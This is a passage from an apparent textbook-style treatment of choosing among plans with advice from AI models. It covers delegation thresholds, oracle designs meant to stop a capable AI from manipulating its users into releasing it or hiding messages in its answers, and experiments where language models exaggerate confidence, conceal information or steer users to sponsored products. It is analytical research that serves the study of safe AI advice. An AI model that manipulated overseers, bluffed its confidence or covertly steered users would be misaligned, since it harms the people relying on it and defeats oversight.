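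### Fixing the acceptable plans in advance

Letting the model decide can work better than listening to its advice. If the council let the model set the flood budget, the model would overspend by at most 5 points, compared with a typical error of 13 under the three messages. The budget would reflect all of the model's information, because nobody would be correcting for its exaggeration. Delegating is much less attractive if the difference in aims is large or unknown. In that case, the council can limit what it will accept before the model chooses.

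Armstrong and Vickers study this arrangement in *A Model of Delegated Project Choice* (2010). A *principal*, here the council, decides which projects to permit, and an *agent* picks one. The principal can verify what the chosen project is like but doesn't know which others were available. Permitting more projects makes it more likely that the agent has something to pick, but also gives it more freedom to pick one that suits only itself.

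Armstrong and Vickers look for the best set of projects to permit. Kleinberg and Kleinberg (2018), in *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search*, ask instead how much the principal loses by delegating at all. Their main model makes these assumptions:

- The agent draws *n* plans independently from the same distribution, and the principal knows *n* and how the plans' values to her are distributed.
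- Each plan is worth zero or more to the principal, and its value to the agent may be completely different.
- The principal announces in advance which plans she will accept, and keeps to it.
- The agent proposes one plan, and the principal can tell what it is worth to her. If she rejects it, she keeps the status quo, which is worth zero.

Under these assumptions, some threshold always gives the principal at least half the expected value of the best plan the agent found, whatever the agent's aims. The threshold in the proof, written θ, is the median value of the best plan, so the best plan has an even chance of exceeding it. Call the amount by which a plan exceeds θ its *excess*, which is zero if the plan falls short. Leaving ties aside, the proof runs as follows:

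1. The best plan is worth at most θ plus the excesses of all *n* plans added together.
2. Half the time, at least one plan clears the threshold. The agent then proposes a plan that clears it, so the principal gets at least θ. This contributes at least ½θ to her average.
3. When only one plan clears the threshold, the agent has to propose that plan, and the principal gets its whole excess. For any given plan, the chance that all the others fall short is at least ½, since there is a ½ chance that all *n* do. The plans are independent, so this chance is the same however good the given plan is. On average, the principal therefore gets at least half of the summed excesses.
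4. Steps 2 and 3 together give at least half of the upper limit in step 1.

The argument comes from a problem about a gambler who sees offers one at a time and must take or leave each. A gambler who accepts the first offer above a suitable threshold can expect at least half of what a prophet who foresaw every offer would get. Kleinberg and Kleinberg noticed that delegation has the same structure, because the agent proposes the first acceptable plan in its order of preference.

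Half is a guarantee for the worst case, and the median is often a poor threshold. Suppose the model finds ten plans with values to the council spread evenly between 0 and 100, and is so hostile that it always proposes the worst plan the council will accept:

| What the council accepts | Average value to the council |
|---|---|
| Anything | 9 |
| Plans worth at least 77 | 78 |
| Plans worth at least 93 (the median rule) | 48 |
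| Council picks the best of the ten itself | 91 |

The median rule leaves the council with nothing half the time. The lower threshold does far better, even against a hostile proposer.

Kleinberg and Kleinberg also cover a case where both sides know the possible plans but not which are feasible, and the agent must bear a cost to find out. A threshold again guarantees the principal half of what she could expect from searching herself, after the costs of checking. To apply the threshold, the cost of checking a plan is divided by the chance that the plan is feasible, and the result is subtracted from the plan's value. A plan worth 60 that costs 5 to check and has a 50% chance of being feasible would count as 60 − 10 = 50.

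The hardest assumption for the council to meet is that it can tell what a plan is worth. A hostile model would search for plans that the council's checks overrate, deliberately exploiting the kind of error that inflates top scores. The council must also be willing to reject a decent plan that falls just below its threshold, because a model that predicted it would give in could ignore the threshold. The proof also relies on the plans being independent, which plans from one model may not be. To use the threshold, the council needs to know how many plans the model considered, which an operator may be able to record, but it doesn't need to know the model's aims.

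### Menus designed to steer the choice

A longer menu doesn't necessarily give the council more control. Kleinberg and Kleinberg prove that, in their setting, checking a single proposal against a fixed set of acceptable plans can produce the same result as any more elaborate procedure. If the model can predict which of ten plans the council will choose, offering all ten is in effect making a single proposal.

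The model could steer the choice by leaving out a strong competing plan or by adding a plan like E, which changed the minimax regret choice from A to C even though E itself was not adopted. The council can make this harder by adding its own plans and not revealing which rule it will use.

An adviser can also steer the choice before it offers any options. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes a shopping assistant that asks mainly about the attribute on which a sponsored product excels. The customer answers truthfully and the system follows those answers, but it never learns that the customer cares more about something else. In the bridge example, a model could ask the council only about speed and then rank plan R first because it is very fast, even though it is unsafe and Q is better. The study used simulated shoppers, so it doesn't measure how often real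 people would be misled. Its more elaborate safeguard did little better than neutral questions, which suggests that the council should list its own criteria before the model asks about any.

### Short answers and unread answers

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) consider a more extreme proposer, an *oracle*, which is an AI system that can only answer questions. (This is Stuart Armstrong, not the economist Mark Armstrong who wrote about delegation.) Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the oracle is extremely capable, that it maximises its reward, that at least one possible answer would lead people to release it, and that being released would earn it the highest reward.

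Their *low-bandwidth oracle* must choose from a short list of answers that its users consider safe. Picking one of the council's four plans conveys two bits of information, as much as two yes-or-no answers. A full ranking of ten plans has more than 3.6 million possible orders, or almost 22 bits, which leaves much more room for a hidden message. The drawback is that the model can't propose anything new, so the council has to write the list itself.

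Even with a short list, whether the answer is correct depends on the reward, which must cover only the current answer. Otherwise the system could give a series of individually harmless answers that are dangerous together. Two oracles that each supply half of an answer could also produce a dangerous combination if nobody can check the first half separately. An answer can also make itself true, as when a prediction that a share price will rise prompts people to buy.

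Some answers are hard to judge even afterwards. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest that when the oracle recommends a research project from a list, the funder also fund one picked at random from that list and reward the oracle based on the difference in results. A council could do this with repairs to two similar streets, but not with repairs to its only bridge, because it would have no second bridge for comparison.

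The *counterfactual oracle* is free to give longer answers, but it earns a reward only when nobody reads them. Occasionally, the system hides an answer from everyone, waits for the outcome and scores the answer automatically. The rest of the time, the oracle shuts down with no reward before people see what it wrote:

reward = accuracy score if the answer stays hidden, 0 if people read it

Manipulating a reader therefore does not raise the model's score. With a suitable scoring rule, such as minus the squared error, the model's best answer is the average of its predicted outcomes if the answer stays hidden. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) makes the same point with a diagram in which the actual state of the world does not influence the reward.

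The drawback is that the forecast predicts what would happen if nobody read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. In their simulation, publishing a forecast changed the result, so a company with a predicted profit of 6 made 7.8. The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones.

A chooser sometimes needs a forecast of what would happen if nobody read the forecast. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask about future risks want predictions they can then prevent from coming true. Scoring only hidden forecasts also works for the probability of a severe winter, because the weather doesn't depend on whether the council reads the forecast. Comparing plans is much harder, because to score a hidden answer about plan B, the council would have to carry out plan B without having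 read the advice. In the 2021 paper's design, no real answers have to be hidden, because the system only imagines that they are when it plans.

Both kinds of oracle require developers to control what the system is rewarded for. A council that buys a finished language model can limit its output to a short list but can't change how it was trained.

### Experiments with language models as interested advisers

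Recent experiments have tested how language models give advice when they have a stake in the choice. In most of them, the researchers supplied the incentive through instructions or a description of the payoffs. The results therefore show how models act on an assigned aim, but not whether they have aims of their own.

Hasani Balyani and colleagues had eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, play the adviser in Crawford and Sobel's game. The models typically reported the true number plus their bias rather than sending vague messages, so a receiver who knew the bias could subtract it. Instructing the models to maximise their own payoff instead of being honest made almost no difference.

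At least some of the models could have been vague. When the researchers told them how many intervals the theory allowed, the four reasoning models often stated a correct interval, in up to 99 percent of messages for the best of them. The other four almost never did. But being vague would not have helped the models in this experiment, because the receiver was a statistical procedure fitted to their messages, which could correct for a constant exaggeration. In the flood-budget example, full disclosure to such a receiver would give the model a squared error of 0.0025, compared with about 0.018 for the three vague messages. The experiment therefore doesn't show what a model would do when it could gain by being vague.

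In an experiment in *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026), a language model gained by exaggerating its confidence. The model reported high or low confidence in a task, and a simulated user decided whether to give it the task. It earned a fee for each task it received, whether or not it succeeded. Complete honesty isn't stable over two rounds of this game, because if the user believed every report, a failure after a confident one would look like bad luck and the model would lose nothing by bluffing.

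The researchers told the model its true chance of success, so it had no reason to be mistaken. It still claimed high confidence on 56 percent of the tasks it would probably fail. On real mathematics questions, where the model had to judge its own chances, the incentive widened the gap between its average confidence and its accuracy from about 10 to 19 percentage points. When it reported at least 90 percent confidence, it was right 74 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent when the researchers asked for its confidence outside the game.

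Arghal and colleagues calculate that a trusting user would lose 68 percent of the potential gains from delegation because of this behaviour. A user who knew exactly how the model exaggerated could recover only 29 percent of that loss. The rest is unrecoverable because the model reports high confidence for both easy and hard tasks, so its reports no longer distinguish them. The exaggeration in the previous experiment was constant, so the council needs to know whether a model's bias shifts its reports or makes them indistinguishable.

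A model's choices also depend on how clearly its incentives are presented. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) let models choose between truthful and misleading reports under two audit policies. When shown each option's expected payoff, the models overwhelmingly concealed information under one policy and told the truth under the other. When they had to work out the best option from a description of the policy, they chose the truthful report much less often. The assumption that a proposer always finds its best move therefore seems to fit these models better when they are given the payoffs.

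Commercial advice gives a more realistic test. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 people choose an e-book, with a random fifth of the catalogue secretly sponsored. The share who picked a sponsored book depended on how the system promoted it:

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Picked a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Higher places in ordinary search results | 22.4% |
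| First places in a chatbot's list, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% |

The difference between the first two rows could be due to chance. Position alone had little effect in this experiment, but persuasive conversation had a large one, so a council that only sees a list may be harder to steer than one that discusses it with the model. However, choosing a free e-book is a low-stakes decision, and the shoppers could read every description themselves. Knowing about the promotion did little to protect them, since the fall from 61.2 to 55.5 percent was not statistically significant.

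Changing the form of the answer may help more than a warning. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, studied how models handle conflicts between a user's interests and a company's, such as when a sponsored product costs more than an otherwise equal rival. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated their tests on ten open models and two from OpenAI, and added a short user request for a table. In 465 of 1,000 pairs of trials with the open models, the model recommended the sponsored option without the request but not with it. The reverse happened in six pairs. The council can likewise ask for a table of every plan's cost, safety and speed, though a table can't reveal a plan that the model left out.

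## Using several models to rank the plans

A council that doubts one model's ranking can ask other models to rank the same plans. Another developer may have no stake in selling flood barriers, and its model may catch a mistake that the first one made. If most of the models rank plan A above plan B, that seems to be better evidence than one model's ranking, though how much better depends on how often the models make the same mistakes.

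### The jury theorem

The usual argument for asking several judges goes back to a 1785 work by the Marquis de Condorcet. According to *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the argument requires each judge to be better than chance and to vote independently of the others. A majority vote then becomes more accurate as the panel grows, approaching certainty.

Suppose that three models each pick the better of two plans 70 percent of the time, with independent errors. The majority is right when at least two of them are right:

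all three right: 0.7³ = 0.343

exactly two right: 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441

majority right: 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

Three models are therefore right 78.4 percent of the time. Five would be right 83.7 percent of the time and nine 90.1 percent.

Voting is less accurate than relying on a single model if the models do worse than chance. If each model is right only 40 percent of the time, a majority of three is right 35 percent of the time. This could happen with a novel flood barrier if most models misunderstand it in the same way.

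### When the models share mistakes

The *correlation* between two models' errors, written *r*, is 0 if a mistake by one says nothing about whether the other is mistaken, and 1 if they are always wrong together. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, use a standard formula for how many independent models a correlated group is worth:

effective number = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × *r*)

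Ten models with a correlation (*r*) of 0.5 are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones (10 ÷ 5.5). Adding more models to the council can't raise the effective number above 1 ÷ *r*, which is 2 here.

The formula measures how much averaging steadies a group's estimates, so it does not by itself show how often a majority vote is right. That also depends on how the models come to share mistakes. In every row of this table, each model is right 70 percent of the time, and in the last two rows the correlation is 0.5:

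| How the errors arise | Majority of three | Majority of very many |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 78% | Nearly 100% |
| On half the questions, all the models copy one source | 74% | 85% |
| Some questions mislead most of the models | 72% | 70% |

In the last row, each model is right about 20 percent of the time on the misleading 30 percent of questions and about 91 percent of the time on the rest. A larger panel is more likely to be right on the ordinary questions but also more likely to be wrong on the misleading ones.

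Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that the right voting method depends on whether most judges share the same errors or only a small group does. They recommend using examples with trusted answers to choose the method before applying it to new cases.

### How strongly the errors correlate

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of these studies of shared mistakes. It uses multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards to compare pairs of models on questions that both got wrong. On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, which had 71 models, the two models chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent.

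Models from the same developer shared more mistakes, by about 7 percentage points on the Hugging Face data and 2 points on Helm. Accuracy mattered more on Helm. By the study's estimates, two models that are both one standard deviation more accurate than average would agree on wrong answers about 13 points more often than two average ones. This may be partly because the questions accurate models still miss have an especially tempting wrong option or a faulty answer key.

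Choosing models from different companies therefore protects less against shared mistakes than one might expect. A model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer on 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. Picking the most accurate models for the council also involves a trade-off, because they tend to share the most mistakes.

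Later studies of language models as judges found similar results. Hossain and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, so the ten were worth about 3.5 independent ones. The correlation was higher among the most accurate judges, even when they came from different companies. The nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* came from seven model families but were worth only 2.0 to 2.5 independent votes. Their majority vote was 8 to 22 percentage points less accurate than it would have been if their errors had been independent, and adding judges beyond the fifth made almost no difference.

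Shared mistakes also make a second model less reliable as a check on the first. For example, if both models overlook cloud cover, the second will not flag a plan that depends on clear skies. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for marking other models, less accurate models got higher scores than they deserved, because the key counted wrong answers as correct whenever it contained the same mistakes.

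### A majority against the best single model

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions about Colombian law. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905, while a majority vote of all 15 scored 0.843. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions. When several models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average.

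The majority vote did better than 11 of the 15 models and about 10 percentage points better than their average, so someone who didn't know which model was best would have gained from using it. This is a bit more favourable to voting than Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that it doesn't help because the models fail together. Correlated errors still lowered the majority's accuracy a lot, since independent models with the same average accuracy would have produced a correct majority about 98 percent of the time. Unequal skill also lowered it, because the vote of the weakest model, which scored 0.577, counted as much as that of the strongest.

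The figure of 98.4 percent doesn't show that the models collectively knew the answers. Each question had four options, so if 15 people guessed at random, at least one would be right on 98.7 percent of the questions.

Some of the hardest questions were about a government resolution that the researchers had not included in the prompt. None of the models had the document, so asking more models could not help. The council would have the same problem if it forgot to give its models the lock-keeper's report of a high river.

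*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found more encouraging results when it compared ways of selecting the right answer from several candidates on seven benchmarks, including competition mathematics. Agreement between different models worked best on all seven, ahead of a model's scores for its own answers. This is consistent with the Colombian result, because a vote can beat those scores and still do worse than the best available model. To follow that model instead, the council would need past questions with known answers to identify it.

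### Asking one model many times

Running one model repeatedly is cheaper than paying for several models, but it adds little. Fortuna and Bertalanič had 13 small open-weight models answer each question up to 30 times and took the most common answer. On five sets of mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions, going from two answers to 30 raised accuracy by only 0.3 to 1.3 percentage points. The chance that at least one answer was right rose much more, but with enough runs a vote returns the answer the model is most likely to give, even if a rarer answer is correct.

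Most of these models had to answer before giving their reasons. The two that reasoned first gained more from giving 30 answers instead of one (about 7 and 3 points), so repeated runs may be more useful with current reasoning models.

Mixing different models helped more. The best team of five answered 83.2 percent of questions correctly, 22 points above its members' average. But as in the Colombian test, the team did not beat its strongest member, which scored 86.8 percent alone.

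### Averaging numerical estimates

The council might ask for a number, such as the probability of a severe winter, and average the replies. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026), 15 open-weight models estimated quantities that are hard to know, like the amount of coffee drunk at a conference. Averaging 30 answers from the same model reduced its error by a median of 1.7 percent. If the answers to each question had been scattered evenly around the truth, averaging would have reduced the error by at least 74 percent.

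Each model made nearly the same mistake every time it answered a given question, so the answers did not scatter around the truth. About 91 percent of the variation in a typical model's errors came from these repeated mistakes. All the models also tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones.

When the models read one another's answers and revised their own, they agreed more but became little more accurate. In teams of five, the spread of the answers fell by 93 percent, but the repeated mistakes stayed about the same size. A council that let its models debate until they agreed might therefore mistake their agreement for strong evidence, even though the answers had barely improved.

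Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6 percent compared with teams that each used only one of the models. None of the 4,928 mixtures did significantly better than a team made up only of the most accurate model. In another study, the same researchers found a mixture of five similar-sized models that beat its best member on this kind of question, so mixing can help when no single model is far ahead. Both studies used fairly small models, and frontier models may behave differently.

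The council can estimate what averaging would do for its own forecast. Suppose that each model's estimate of a severe winter is typically off by 0.10 and that the errors have a correlation of 0.6, about what the study found between single answers from different models. Then:

error variance of the average = 0.10² × (0.6 + 0.4 ÷ N)

With ten models, the typical error falls from 0.10 to 0.08, and adding more never brings it below about 0.077. Ten independent models would have reduced it to 0.03.

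### Plans without an answer key

Nearly all this evidence comes from questions with known answers, so the researchers could tell when models agreed on a mistake. The council has no known answers for its bridges and flood barriers, so it can't tell how often its models are wrong together. A correlation measured on law questions may be too high or too low for town planning.

In the study closest to ranking plans, Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés suited job descriptions, then compared a sample of the ratings with human ones. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, their differences from the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. This figure probably exaggerates the models' shared mistakes, because an odd human rating makes all the models look wrong in the same direction.

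Some choices between plans may have no right answer. If the two bridge repairs P and Q are on a par, the jury theorem does not apply, because it assumes that there is a right answer. A vote of eight to two for Q then shows only that most of the models give more weight to speed than the others do, and the council has no obligation to share the models' values.

### When majorities go round in a circle

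Majority voting among consistent models can produce a circle, as it did with the three jurors earlier. Suppose three models use the council's payoffs for the winter budget. Two maximise expected utility but disagree about the probability of a severe winter. The other is cautious and uses gamma-maximin, the rule that looks at each plan's lowest expected utility:

| Model | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Forecast of 0.47 | A, B, C, D |
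| Forecast of 0.6 | B, C, A, D |
| Cautious, over the range 0.2 to 0.6 | C, A, D, B |

Two of the three models rank A above B, two rank B above C, and two rank C above A. Whichever plan the council adopts, two of the three models will have ranked another plan above it. Chawla and colleagues, who studied similar cycles within a single model's choices, note that voting theorists have long known this can happen.

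How often such circles appear depends on what is being ranked and who ranks it. If three models each ranked three plans at random, the chance of a circle would be 1 in 18. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that circles arise under mild assumptions about how people rank a language model's answers, and that they cannot be represented by scoring each answer with a single number. But *Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP* (2026) found no circles when it compared four models by several measures, probably because one model was clearly ahead.

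Circles can't occur if an odd number of models all maximise expected utility with the council's payoffs and differ only in their forecasts. As the probability of a severe winter rises, the ranking of any two of the council's plans reverses at most once. The majority's choice between any two plans therefore always matches that of the model with the middle forecast, and that model's ranking is consistent. A circle means that the models disagree about something other than the weather, such as values or how much caution to use.

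### What Arrow's theorem rules out

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no voting rule can avoid this kind of trouble altogether. Suppose there are at least three plans, and each model may submit any complete ranking. Arrow's theorem states that no rule for combining the rankings can meet all of these conditions:

- It always produces a complete and consistent ranking.
- If every model puts X above Y, so does the combined ranking.
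- The combined order of X and Y depends only on how the models order those two plans.
- No single model decides the outcome whatever the others submit.

Majority voting on each pair meets the last three conditions but fails the first, as the circle shows. The Borda count always produces a ranking, possibly with ties, but violates the third condition, as the vote on the bridge repairs did. With three points for first place, two for second and one for third, A and C get 6 points each, B gets 5 and D gets 1. If the council removes D and counts again, the other three plans tie, so keeping D pushes B into third place.

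Another method, Kemeny–Young, picks the ranking that disagrees with the models' rankings on the fewest pairs of plans. In this example, three rankings tie, each with a different plan in first place, so the council would need another way to choose among them.

Forcing a full order can still be worthwhile. *LLMs Judge Themselves* (2025) had language models rank one another's answers and combined the rankings by several methods. The combined rankings matched people's rankings better than individual models' rankings did, and the Kemeny–Young method came closest. A full order is reasonable when the differences between models are mostly noise, but in the council's example the differences come from different forecasts and different attitudes to caution.

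Arrow's theorem applies to rankings, so the council can avoid it by asking the models for more than a ranking. It could average their estimates of the probability of a severe winter and calculate each plan's expected utility itself. This would keep the council's values separate from the models' predictions, but averaging would not remove mistakes the models share.

### Keeping only unanimous comparisons

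The council can also accept a *partial ranking* instead of a complete one. Under a unanimity rule, plan X ranks above plan Y only if every model puts it there, and all other pairs stay unranked. This ranking can't contain a circle, because if every model puts X above Y and Y above Z, every model also puts X above Z. Wang's proposed ensemble of scoring models works similarly.

For the winter budget, all three models rank both A and C above D, but they agree on no other pair. The council can drop D, which leaves A, B and C, the same shortlist that maximality gave. The unanimity rule adds no information here, but it also doesn't produce a ranking that the models' answers don't support.

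Requiring unanimity lets one poor model block any comparison. Even with good models, adding more makes unanimity rarer. If ten models each rank a pair correctly 90 percent of the time, with independent errors, all ten will rank it correctly only 35 percent of the time. Models with correlated errors agree more often, but some of their unanimous rankings will be shared mistakes.

A less strict rule accepts a comparison when a large enough majority of the models supports it. With four plans, requiring support from more than three-quarters of the models rules out circles. Each model can agree with at most three of the comparisons in a circle of four. If more than three-quarters of the models supported each comparison, the models would agree with more than three of the four on average, which is impossible. With ten models and four plans, the council could accept any comparison that at least eight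 models support, and at least one plan would remain unbeaten. With ten plans, support must exceed nine-tenths, so all ten models would have to agree.

### What agreement and disagreement reveal

Suppose the council starts with no view on whether A or B is better, and three models that are each right 70 percent of the time all choose A. If their errors are independent, the chance that A is better is 93 percent. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the chance is 76 or 78 percent in the two cases described earlier. If the models always err together, it is 70 percent, the same as with one model. Unanimous support is some evidence for a plan, but the council should give it a weight closer to that of one good opinion than of three independent ones.

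Agreement among the models makes it less likely that plan A came first because of a random error in one model's output. But the models may all prefer A because they lack the same local information or because they all give the riverside houses too little weight.

If models rank the plans differently, they differ in their forecasts, values or information, or at least one has made an error. The rankings can help the council find out which. If one model returns A, C, D, B and another returns B, A, C, D, both orders fit the council's payoffs, and the models may disagree only about the chance of a severe winter. A better forecast could then settle the matter. If a model ranks C first, the council should instead ask which payoffs or rule it used.

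The outvoted model may be right. In the Colombian test, the best model was right and the majority was wrong on at least 6 percent of the questions.

### How people use a second opinion

Even good second opinions help only if people use them well. *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) reports three experiments in which people judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, with advice from an AI model that was right on 15 of the 20 reviews. In the first experiment, with 428 participants, those who also saw another person's opinion on every review followed the AI's wrong advice less often. But they also rejected its correct advice more often, and their accuracy did not change significantly. The second experiment, with 516 participants, had similar results whether the researchers described the second opinion as coming from a person or from another AI model.

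Some of the second opinions were poor. One group of participants saw opinions that matched the AI's only 30 percent of the time. Given how often the AI was right, those opinions can't have been correct on more than about 55 percent of the reviews. The experiments show that a second opinion isn't automatically useful, but they provide less evidence about the effect of a good one.

The third experiment had 336 participants, some of whom could choose when to see a second opinion. Those who asked for at least one followed wrong advice less often without rejecting correct advice more often, but only when the second opinions usually agreed with the AI. Lu and colleagues had to compare them with similar people who had no such option, so this result is weaker evidence than the randomised comparisons.

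In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) varied the number of AI advisers. In their first study, 260 people predicted incomes, reoffending or the outcome of speed dates, with advice from one, three or five simple prediction programs that were each right 70 percent of the time. People made better decisions with three advisers than with one in two of the three tasks. For incomes, average accuracy rose from 70.6 to 73.7 percent. Five advisers gave no significant improvement over one.

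Unanimous advice was hard to resist even when it was wrong. In the income task, people whose first answer was right kept it only 21 percent of the time when all three advisers disagreed, compared with 60 percent when only two did. With five advisers, a four-to-one split still improved accuracy, but a three-to-two split did not. Tsuchiya and Baba think the near-even split left people confused.

Splitting one system's advice into parts does not replace a real second opinion. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), splitting the advice changed how often people followed the AI but not how well they distinguished its good advice from its bad. The AI was right 75 percent of the time, and when people overruled it, they were more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one.

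Another approach is to collect the opinions separately. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) tested a procedure in which a person and an AI system decide independently, and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. Across ten datasets, this was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice. People who saw the advice were better at rejecting it when it was wrong, but they tended to stick to their own answer when the AI was right, which was more common. The council could do this by having two councillors write down their rankings before either sees the models' rankings, and using the second councillor's only where the first disagrees with the models.

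## Asking, testing and waiting before choosing

If the council is still undecided after seeing several models' rankings, it may not have to choose at once. It can buy a forecast, ask its own members what they care about, try part of a plan, or wait. Each of these takes money or time, so the council needs some idea of how much the new information would improve its choice.

### What a perfect forecast would be worth

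The *value of information* is the gain in expected utility from choosing after learning something instead of before. Suppose someone could tell the council for certain whether the winter will be mild or severe. The council would adopt plan A for a mild winter and plan B for a severe one, and get 100 either way. Without that knowledge, the best it can do is the better of A and B at the true probability *p* of a severe winter:

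value of knowing the winter = 100 − the larger of 100(1 − *p*) and 100*p*

| Probability of a severe winter | Best plan without the forecast | Value of knowing the winter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | A, worth 80 | 20 |
| 0.4 | A, worth 60 | 40 |
| 0.5 | A or B, worth 50 | 50 |
| 0.6 | B, worth 60 | 40 |

Perfect foresight is therefore worth between 20 and 50 units over the council's range for *p*. It is worth most when the two winters are equally likely, because the council is then most likely to pick the wrong plan.

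These figures assume that, without foresight, the council would pick the better plan for the true *p*, which it doesn't know. If it would adopt A regardless, foresight is worth 100*p*, or 20 to 60. If it would choose C to be safe, foresight is worth 55 whatever *p* is.

Learning *p* is worth much less than learning what the winter will be. If the council would otherwise adopt A, learning the exact value of *p* changes nothing when *p* is 0.5 or lower, but when *p* is 0.6 the council gains 20 by switching to B. That 20 is also A's largest regret, the figure that minimax regret uses to compare plans. A plan's largest regret is always the most that the council could gain over that plan by resolving the uncertainty behind the regret.

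### When a test could change the choice

Suppose the council can buy a seasonal forecast that is right 70 percent of the time, whichever kind of winter is coming. If *p* is 0.2 and the forecast is "severe", the probability of a severe winter rises to 0.14 ÷ 0.38, or about 37 percent. Plan A is still better than B, and a "mild" forecast would strengthen the case for A. The forecast is worth nothing to the council because it would adopt A either way.

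At higher values of *p*, the forecast can change the choice. A council that adopts A on "mild" and B on "severe" gets 70 on average at every value of *p*. That is 20 more than it would get without the forecast if *p* is 0.5, and 10 more if *p* is 0.6. If *p* is below 0.3, the council would do better to ignore the forecast.

The same reasoning applies to tests of the plans themselves. An engineer might offer to check whether plan D's weaker equipment is better than the council assumed. If the check could raise both of D's payoffs by at most 10, D would still not come first under any of the rules that pick a single plan, so the council shouldn't pay for the check to help with this choice.

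### When the value of a test is uncertain

The 70 percent forecast is worth between 0 and 20 units, depending on *p*. A test is clearly worth buying if it costs less than the bottom of its range, and clearly not if it costs more than the top. Perfect foresight would clearly be worth buying at a price of 15. The 70 percent forecast at a price of 5 falls within its range, so whether it is worth buying depends on *p*.

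The council can deal with this by adding "buy the forecast and follow it" to its list of options. After subtracting the forecast's price, that plan is worth 65 at every value of *p*. It beats B and C over the whole range, which leaves only A to compare with it. A is better if *p* is below 0.35. Buying the forecast is the best choice under gamma-maximin, because 65 is the highest guaranteed value. It is also the best choice under minimax regret, because its largest regret is 15, compared with 25 for A. The council can therefore justify buying the forecast without agreeing on *p* or on which of these two rules to use.

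However, the forecast is worth 65 only if the council will adopt B when the forecast is "severe". After that result, the probability of a severe winter could be anywhere from about 0.37 to 0.78, so A and B would be unranked again. If the council then applied gamma-maximin afresh, it would pick C, which guarantees 45, over B, whose lowest expected utility is 37. The council should therefore write down what it will do on each result before it pays for the forecast. If it doesn't expect to keep to that plan, it should recalculate what the forecast is worth.

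### Asking about values

The council hasn't settled how much weight to give safety when choosing between the two bridge repairs, and a forecast can't determine that weight. P is the safer repair and Q the faster one, and the council accepts any safety weight from 0.4 to 0.7. If it chooses Q and the right weight is 0.7, Q scores 5.2 to P's 6.5, a shortfall of 1.3 points. If it chooses P and the right weight is 0.4, P scores 5 to Q's 6.4, a shortfall of 1.4 points.

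The council can remove both risks by asking whether the safety weight is above 5/9. If it is, P is better, and if it isn't, Q is at least as good. Asking whether the weight is above 0.55 works almost as well. If the answer is no, Q is best. If the answer is yes, P could fall short of Q by at most 0.05 points, which hardly justifies another question.

Few councillors could say whether their safety weight exceeds 5/9. P scores four points higher than Q on safety and five lower on speed, so a more natural way to ask the same question is whether four points of safety are worth more than five of speed. This restates the original choice, so it helps only if the councillors find the trade-off easier to judge in this form, perhaps because they remember how long a closure they accepted for the last safety improvement.

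### Choosing questions by regret

With more plans and more criteria, it is harder to see which question to ask. Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006), in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, developed a method for software that recommends products to people whose preferences it only partly knows. The software goes through these steps:

1. Find the option with the smallest largest regret, counting every set of preferences that fits the user's answers so far.
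2. Stop if that regret is low enough, or if a further question would cost the user more than it could gain.
3. Otherwise, ask whether some part of the user's utility is above a certain value.
4. Rule out the preferences that conflict with the answer, and return to the first step.

People find it hard to put numbers on their preferences, so each question is a choice between a certain result and a gamble. The council's 45 for plan C came from this kind of comparison.

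Some ways of choosing questions reduce regret much faster than others. One strategy asks about whichever value is most uncertain and halves its range. Another considers only the option the software would currently recommend and the rival that would make that recommendation look worst, then asks about the most uncertain value in either. Boutilier and colleagues compared these and other strategies on a car-rental problem with about 62 billion possible combinations of features. The largest regret was about 18 percent of the best option's value at the start, and the second strategy cut it to under 2 percent on average after 80 questions. Halving the widest range did much worse because it used questions on cars that nobody could rent.

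These tests used simulated users who always answered accurately, so the results show how efficient the questions are, but not how well people cope with 80 of them. The paper suggests treating a reply of "I don't know" as a sign that the two options are nearly equal in value. That would be a mistake for P and Q, because raising P's safety by half a point didn't settle the choice.

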